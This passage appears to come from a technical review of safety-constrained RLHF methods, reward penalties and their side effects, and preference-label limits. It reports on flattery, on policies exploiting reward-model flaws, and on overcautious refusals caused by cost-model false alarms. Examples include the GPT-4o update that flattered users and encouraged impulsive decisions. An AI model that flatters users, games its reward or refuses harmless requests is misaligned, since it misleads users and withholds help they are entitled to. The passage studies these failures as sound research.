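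Once λ has settled, the best policy under the constraint is also a best policy for that fixed λ, so a perfect sweep that included this value should have matched the adjustable weight. The seven fixed weights tested were widely spaced and could easily have missed it. The KL penalty may also have differed. Safe RLHF divides by $1+\lambda$, which keeps that penalty at the same strength relative to the combined signal, whereas a fixed weight of 100 would overwhelm an ordinary KL penalty. Changing λ during training may also help the optimizer. The comparison is decent evidence that an adjustable weight avoids the search for a good fixed weight, but not that it reaches balances no fixed weight can.

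The main result has limits too. Alpaca-7B is an old, small model that gave harmful answers half the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. All the conversations were single-turn. Three rounds of new attack prompts and labels also contributed to the fall in harmful answers to 2.45%, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the multiplier.

### What an average can hide

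Suppose 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other 10, which are harmful, have a cost of +9. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero and λ stops rising. If the harmless responses become safer, the policy can produce more harmful ones and still meet the limit. If each harmless response costs −2, up to 18 of the 100 can cost +9. A policy can also meet a stricter limit of −3 while producing harmful responses, since 86 responses at −5 and 14 at +9 average just below −3.

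Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost already met the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little further progress. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe in their logs.

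Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with $\max(C, 0)$. Safe responses then compete on helpfulness alone and earn nothing for being extra safe, while unsafe ones pay λ for each unit of cost above zero. The weight follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\,\text{mean}[\max(C,0)],\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

In the example with 90 safe and 10 harmful responses, the mean is 0.9, so at a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.09, whereas Safe RLHF would leave it unchanged. RePO's λ never falls, so it isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues started it at 1 and capped it at 15. If the model keeps producing unsafe responses, λ eventually reaches the cap, and after that the method applies a fixed penalty to them.

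The table shows their results. The cost model graded one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o graded another, which overlapped little with the first.

| Model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model (%) | Safe, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
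| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF shows the problem with averages. Its average cost was far below zero, but more than 9% of its responses still exceeded the safety threshold. RePO was safer according to both graders and more helpful according to the reward model. The same cost model was used to train the policies and grade their responses, so GPT-4o's lower figures are probably more reliable.

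Peng and colleagues' comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF doesn't quite isolate the effect of the rectified cost, although they treat it as if it does. In their RePO runs, they also scaled the reward signal down to a tenth of the cost signal for Alpaca and a twentieth for Llama, but their listed settings for Safe RLHF include no such scaling. Some of the safety gain may come from this extra weight on the cost signal.

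### Leaving a margin and testing the result

Training can only estimate the average cost from samples, so a policy may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\text{mean}(C) + K\,\text{std}(C) \le \tau$$

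Here τ is the limit, and $K$ grows when the developer demands more confidence or has fewer samples. After training, the method runs the policy on held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds τ, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that a developer can cap the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit, for example at 10%. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. The second assumption fails when people deliberately look for prompts that break the model.

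The guarantee also covers only the average cost, as measured by the cost model. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −1.1 and 10% have a cost of +9, for an average of −0.09. On 4,000 held-out prompts, a typical upper bound at 90% confidence would be about −0.03, so the policy would pass a limit of zero even though one in ten of its responses is harmful.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so this result supports the theory. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials are better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test's ability to catch a bad policy. In a separate experiment with one run per setting, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9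 and −12.

GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, using policies trained from Llama 3.2-3B. HC-RLHF won 55% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%. It won 46% on harmlessness and lost 29%. The helpfulness result is odd, because tightening a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward. Either the Safe RLHF run stopped short of its optimum, or GPT-4's helpfulness judgments differed from the reward model's.

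The limit τ is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the two label terms from the cost model's loss and kept only the comparisons. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a developer could set τ to 0 or −12 without knowing how much harm either value allows.

Even with a well-placed zero, choosing the limit takes judgement. Dai and colleagues set it at 0 in their first round and −3 in the next two. A developer probably wants to control the share of harmful responses, but neither limit corresponds to a particular share. If every harmful response had a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0, the average cost would equal that share, but a rude remark would count as much as instructions for a weapon.

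### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier updates altogether. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0\big)$$

with λ fixed and $d$ now standing for the limit itself. Unlike RePO, this rectifies the average rather than each response, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

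Their theorem guarantees that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a weight λ of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, a λ of 100 is enough. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the guarantee requires a λ twice as large.

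The team picked a moderate λ by trial. When they tuned it between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every response was safe according to their cost model, but many had low helpfulness scores. In theory, once λ is large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further shouldn't change the best policy. The loss of helpfulness may come from how training applies the penalty, at full strength when a batch's average exceeds the limit and not at all otherwise. A large λ then pushes the policy sharply each time the average exceeds the limit. The developer must also search for a weight again, which the multiplier was meant to avoid.

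Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model. Theirs is a classifier that is trained only on safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm. They tested each change separately and had people judge the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty weight | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
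| New classifier | Fixed | 93.6 | 90.3 |

The new cost model helped more than the fixed penalty, and using both helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. The test prompts came from the same curated collection as the classifier's training data, so the comparison favours the new cost model.

Safe RLHF's cost model seems to react to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. A version of the new classifier trained on Safe RLHF's training data flagged 22 safe responses and missed 8 unsafe ones.

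Such errors do more damage under a constraint than under a fixed weight. A false alarm penalizes one harmless answer in both cases, but under a constraint it also raises the average cost. This increases λ, which applies to every response, so the model is likely to refuse too often.

It isn't clear how typical the 422 errors are. They imply an overall accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues measured 85% or more, so the two evaluations must differ in some important way.

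Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking term in the loss. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, so they argue that rankings can outweigh labels. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a safe response ranked as slightly more harmful ends up with a cost of about +0.1. But the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it includes both responses' labels in every pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of rankings. With that weighting, the second response would settle at −0.45, which counts as safe.

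Researchers disagree about which part of the cost model's loss matters. Chittepu and colleagues use only the comparisons, while Pandit and colleagues use only the labels. Dai and colleagues had tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The quality of the labelled data may matter more than the choice of loss.

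### A separate weight for each example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own multiplier. The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit on that example and falls once the policy meets it. In a set of 90 safe and 10 harmful examples, the multipliers for the safe examples would fall to zero and those for the harmful examples would keep growing.

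They use supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of examples, rather than reinforcement learning. In the safety experiment, training keeps a 7-billion-parameter Llama model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. Each unsafe prompt adds a constraint that the probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold, and each harmless prompt adds a constraint that this probability must stay below another. This set-up needs no cost model during training.

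Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers could grow until they dominate training. A relaxed version of the method therefore loosens the limit for individual examples, but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. This penalizes one large exception more than many small ones adding up to the same amount.

The researchers measured the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples. For safety, it was 0.09 with separate multipliers, 0.31 with a constraint on the average, and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. Separate multipliers also kept the model closer to the helpful reference. In a second task, ranking passages for a search system, they tried a tighter average limit and larger fixed penalties, but the largest violations remained.

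With separate multipliers, the safety model refused every harmful prompt in a held-out set and lost 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions. Average constraints and the other baselines lost 9% at the same refusal rate. On another set of prompts, a cost model from Safe RLHF classified 96% of the safety model's responses as harmless.

Reinforcement learning generates new responses at every step, so a developer can't keep a multiplier for each response, but could keep one for each prompt. The constraints in this experiment also treat refusal as the only acceptable answer to an unsafe prompt. A model trained this way would learn to refuse the fireworks question if the training data marked it as unsafe, even though a limited answer could be safe and useful.

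## Effects of a penalty on behaviour it does not measure

A penalty depends only on what the developer measures, but it also changes other behaviour that tends to vary with that quantity. Suppose a policy can answer a trivia question with just a name, or with the name and 30 more tokens on why it might be wrong. If the reward model scores the longer answer 0.5 points higher, training makes that answer more likely. A length penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens lowers the longer answer's score by 1.2 points more than the short one's, so training now makes the short answer more likely. The policy's answers become shorter, as the developer intended, but they also sound more certain.

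The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives the size of this side effect. For any behaviour $b$ and cost $c$,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[b] = -\frac{\text{Cov}(b,c)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is across the current policy's responses to the same prompt. If longer responses contain more hedging, raising a length penalty reduces hedging, and a small β makes the effect larger.

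Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where correcting one flaw in a reward shifts the policy towards exploiting another, and true quality doesn't improve. Reward models usually have several flaws that a policy could exploit. In an independent audit of the reward model they used, 10 of the 17 features tested raised the reward even though a language model judge rated them negatively. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

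### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

They tested for substitution using the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier, which trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. They asked each model 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

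| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

A team that checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

The runs at λ = 0 stayed close to the starting model on accuracy and confidence, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes models overconfident about chance outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. That division alone doesn't explain the change either, because the λ = 0 runs also used GRPO and their confidence did not rise. However, this experiment can't rule out that the division amplified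 the effect of the penalty.

Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it shifted the policy towards confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues expect this shift because other studies have found that reward models favour confident answers, but they did not test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in the trained policies' responses. They also did not count refusals, which would lower measured accuracy too.

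The penalty was harsh, because on the Bradley–Terry scale 100 extra tokens are worth 8 points only if 99.97% of annotators would prefer the longer answer. At λ = 4, the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the margin of error, and at λ = 8 the 95% confidence interval ran from 29% to 52%. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but it used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't show how often a milder penalty would do the same.

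Flattery was another plausible side effect, but Lamparth and colleagues found that the length penalty had no significant effect on how often their trained models changed an answer after a user questioned it. A length penalty might encourage flattery because responses that endorse a user's behaviour can be shorter. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post.

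### Outcomes that look the same on a fixed test set

They classify the result of correcting a reward by whether the trained policy's true quality rises or falls and whether any of its other known flaws change.

| Change in quality | No other flaw changes | Another flaw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

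The run at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of quality and stated confidence is the other flaw. A correction's class can also change with the data used to estimate it, for example if a developer switches from human preferences to a language model's.

Researchers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed test set, measuring, for example, how often it ranks the better response higher or whether its scores still rise with length. But a trained policy writes its own responses, and length may correlate with different features in those responses than in the test set.

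Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each on a standard scale, and only accuracy matters for quality. The developer removes length from the sum. In the test set, where the three properties are unrelated, the correction looks ideal because length no longer affects the score and the score's correlation with accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

The developer now trains four starting models at β = 1. They differ only in how the length of their responses correlates with confidence and accuracy.

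| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four policies produce shorter answers. If a model's shorter answers also tend to be more confident, confidence rises as length falls. The test result is the same in every row because the reward model and the test responses have not changed. Lamparth and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no score computed on such a test set can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the researchers know the true quality of every test response.

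The table reverses one sign from the paper's proof. In the proof, the second flaw shrinks in the two middle cases. This still counts as redirection because the paper's definition covers any change. A developer might welcome a flaw shrinking, so a report of side effects should give their direction.

The paper also proves that measurements on the trained policies' own responses are enough to determine the outcome of correcting the reward. The developer trains one policy on the old reward and one on the corrected reward, then compares their quality and their other flaws. This result is nearly true by definition, since those comparisons define the outcome. In practice, it depends on a good measure of quality and a complete enough list of flaws.

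The impossibility result does not apply if the test responses come from the starting model itself and β is known. A developer can then estimate the trained policy's behaviour by giving more weight to the responses that training would favour. This works badly when training favours responses that the starting model rarely gives.

Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning. This correlation is strong enough to help discard poor reward models, but too weak to confirm that a particular correction worked.

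### Re-tests of two corrections and a survey of 30

The researchers applied two length corrections to five reward models to test whether this gap matters for published methods. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and selected the one each reward model scored highest, instead of training a model, which would have taken more compute.

Post-hoc calibration, which Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. Mechanistic reward shaping, from Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones, and removes that direction.

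Calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But picking the best response only involves comparing answers to the same prompt. The table gives the average absolute correlation between score and length, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | No correction | Calibration | Reward shaping |
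|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Same-prompt correlation, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

Calibration changed one reward model's slight preference for longer answers on AlpacaEval (a correlation of 0.088) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.228). For another reward model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, though for the other four it changed by less than a point. Reward shaping raised the AlpacaEval win rate for four reward models and lowered it to 46.2% for the fifth.

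These results show that a correction can pass a check on pooled data and still fail in the cases that matter. They don't demonstrate substitution, because the researchers tracked only one flaw, length. The researchers also left the calibration strength at its default, and some of them had helped develop reward shaping.

Their survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests above. For another 12, the publications reported that the trained policy improved but did not measure a stated list of other flaws. For the remaining 13, they did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

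One of the five failures came from balancing the preference data by length. The resulting policy's responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. In comparisons with the uncorrected policy, a GPT-4o judge preferred the new policy 25% of the time and the uncorrected one 45% of the time. Among the 12 with improvements, one team did measure refusals of harmless prompts, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

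The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely look for side effects. It provides little evidence of how common side effects are, because a correction that had none would also fail this standard if nobody had checked for them.

### Answers that became too short without a length penalty

A reward can change the length of a model's responses even when it has no term for length. Preference training often makes answers longer, but in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) found that responses grew steadily shorter as they trained a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Many responses were also incomplete. They rewarded correct answers, using automatic checks where possible and a reward model elsewhere.

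They added a penalty that applies only to wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group:

$$r_{\text{length}} = -\,\text{clip}\big(\ell_{\min} - \ell,\; 0,\; P_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the wrong answer, $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct one, and $P_{\max}$ caps the penalty. If the correct answers in a group have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 50 tokens is penalized for the missing 70, up to the cap, while a wrong answer of 150 tokens gets no penalty. Correct answers are not penalized for being short.

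The term stopped the decline in length. Its effect on accuracy, averaged over three training runs, was mixed.

| Test | Without length term (%) | With length term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |

Gulhane and Indurthi emphasize the gains in mathematics, but the average over all five tests is 43.1% in both columns. The accuracy reward had also been rising as responses got shorter. The experiment shows that a developer can stop an unwanted drift in length, but gives little evidence that the drift lowered overall accuracy.

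### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product involved a bonus rather than a penalty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

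This can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 points higher on user ratings. Training then favours the flattering answer if the ratings have a weight above 0.6.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether the model is pleasing them too much. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

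This is the company's own early assessment, and the company did not publish the weights or a run without the ratings. The account is therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and included the score in GPT-5's training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding sycophancy to the reward or show what else that changed.

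### What to measure before and after adding a term

Before training, a developer can use the covariance formula to find, with little compute, which behaviours a penalty may affect. This involves sampling several responses per prompt from the starting model, measuring the quantity to be penalized, and checking which other behaviours vary with it. For a length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least confidence and sycophancy as well as length. Hedging, formatting and refusals are also worth including. The covariances change as the policy changes, so a training run is still needed to measure the penalty's actual effects.

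The main comparison needs two policies that differ only in the new term, with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. The developer should generate fresh responses from both and measure quality and every behaviour on the list. The quality judge should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may reward the same flaws. The comparison also needs several seeds, because TriviaQA accuracy varied so much at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues also advise repeating it from a second, unrelated starting model, because the same reward can have different side effects with a different starting model.

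A new term can also change the spread of the rewards, which acts like a change in β. Measuring the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of responses before and after adding the term helps to distinguish this scaling effect from a side effect of the term itself.

If quality falls, the developer can retrain with a weaker penalty. If that gives better quality than no penalty, the original penalty was too strong. If no penalty strength improves on training without one, the penalized feature was probably informative about quality, as length is when a question needs a detailed answer.

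Before release, a developer can run a similar check on realistic conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymized conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This tests the new model's responses, although the earlier replies still come from the old one.

Even a long list of behaviours will miss some. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The habit also spread to other modes during training. Employees' reports helped reveal the problem, and OpenAI removed the reward.

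## What preference labels say about a trade-off

In preference-only training, the weight each goal gets relative to the others comes partly from the labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. But the label used to train the reward model records only which response won, not why.

The label also doesn't record how much the difference between the two responses matters. Correcting a spelling mistake counts as one win, the same as removing a dangerous error from medical advice.

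Training on many labels recovers part of this information. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the fitted reward doesn't determine how much a rater valued caution or brevity. If every cautious answer in the data is also short, a reward for caution and a reward for brevity fit the labels equally well, but they give different scores when the policy writes a long, cautious answer.

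### A 60/40 split between helpfulness and harm

Suppose many annotators compare complying with a risky request and refusing it. Of these, 60% judge helpfulness and choose complying, while 40% judge harm and choose refusing. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58. If the reference model complied half the time, the trained model would comply 98% of the time.

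In the table, complying has an assumed value of 1 point for each annotator in the 60% group, and how bad it is for the rest varies.

| Value of complying to the 40% | Average value of complying | Fitted score difference | Share complying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 98% |
| −10 | −3.4 | 0.405 | 98% |
| −100 | −39.4 | 0.405 | 98% |

The severity of the harm affects the result only if it changes a labeler's choice. If the proportions were reversed, the policy would comply about 2% of the time, even if the harm were trivial.

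An explicit penalty can grow with the harm only if the cost measures severity. A cost model trained only on comparisons has the same problem here as the reward model.

Real reward models can be more decisive than this example suggests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Developers often keep only the majority choice, which makes a 60/40 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

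On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on aggregated ratings scored two responses to the same prompt 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem of wide gaps between responses that annotators disagreed about.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or criterion. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its chance of winning a comparison, averaged over all the responses in the set. The proof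 assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

With only two responses, the majority choice gets the higher score, but with three or more, the ranking of two responses can depend on what else is in the data. The next table adapts an example from the proof. In it, 60% of annotators value a full answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value a limited answer at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values a refusal at 2.

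| Answer | Average value | Wins against full | Wins against limited | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Limited | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

(The Borda count includes a comparison of each answer with itself, which counts as half a win.)

The full answer has the highest average value and wins a majority of comparisons against each alternative. But the reward model gives the limited answer the highest score because the limited answer beats the refusal so often. If the data contained no refusals, the full answer would score higher than the limited one.

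Borda count is equivalent to replacing each annotator's values with percentile ranks and averaging those ranks. An annotator's least preferred answer therefore gets the same rank whether they consider it catastrophic or only slightly worse than the alternatives. This can be an advantage, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favourite answer last.

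The ranking matches average utility (the average value across annotators) when individual values vary around the average in the same way for every response, for example when the variation is independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Judgements that mix helpfulness and harm usually don't meet this condition, because annotators may roughly agree on the value of a polite refusal while disagreeing strongly about a useful but dangerous answer.

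### What comparisons cannot identify

Pairwise choices alone cannot always determine which response has the higher average value, whatever voting rule combines them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, A and B, and two possible populations. A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the other, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. In both populations, half the people choose B. Any method that uses only these choices must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for at least one of them, even with unlimited data.

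This proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more. In practice, a person who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, so choice frequencies can reveal how strong a preference is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, represent this with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user, with values between 0 and 1. The frequencies still don't determine a response's average value across users, because the chance of choosing a response doesn't rise in proportion to its value.

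Suppose users choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and each user makes one comparison. One theoretical bound implies that every training method then has some population for which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average value. Ordinary reward-model training and DPO do even worse in their worst cases, particularly when training must also keep the policy near a reference model. These worst-case results don't show how much value is lost on a typical dataset.

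Preference labels can leave a trade-off unresolved even when they all come from one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider one person choosing between a model that gives better medical advice and a model that writes with more style. The labels show one win for each model whether the person cares mainly about medicine or about style, so we can't tell from them which model the person would rather have. Repeating the comparisons doesn't help much, because almost everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to a mistake.

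Preference labels don't show which prompts matter more. This is a problem because training can improve results on some prompts at the expense of others. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples and found that the loss on 27% of them ended up higher than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a related result for a model that can't always tell which prompts call for which strategy. A strategy that works fairly well on every prompt may not be the best on any of them, so comparisons can undervalue it. They think this mainly harms reasoning, where backtracking looks wasteful on problems that didn't need it, and may matter less for safety training.

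### Harmful answers and distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset to test the effect of mixed labels. Annotators had labelled half of its comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reward models on each half and on both together. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and recorded how often it scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

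| Labels and type of reward model | Helpfulness accuracy (%) | Harmful response preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, standard model | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness labels, standard model | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both sets, standard model | 68.2 | 25.1 |
| Both sets, distributional model, average score | 66.2 | 32.1 |
| Both sets, distributional model, lowest 1% | 66.2 | 13.4 |

The combined reward model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy but preferred the harmful response about seven times as often as the harmlessness-trained one.

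This experiment deliberately made the problem worse than it was in the original data, where the prompts in the harmlessness half were mostly attempts to elicit harm, so a reward model could work out which criterion applied. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This added noise, because GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as them. The result is good evidence of what happens when the criterion is hidden, but the effect is probably smaller when prompts reveal it. The experiment also tested only reward models, not policies trained on them.

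The last two rows of the table use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The version in the table instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training fits either version to ordinary preference labels, with no record of which criterion the annotators used.

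A developer can rank responses by a pessimistic score, such as the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its pessimistic score is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the safe answer.

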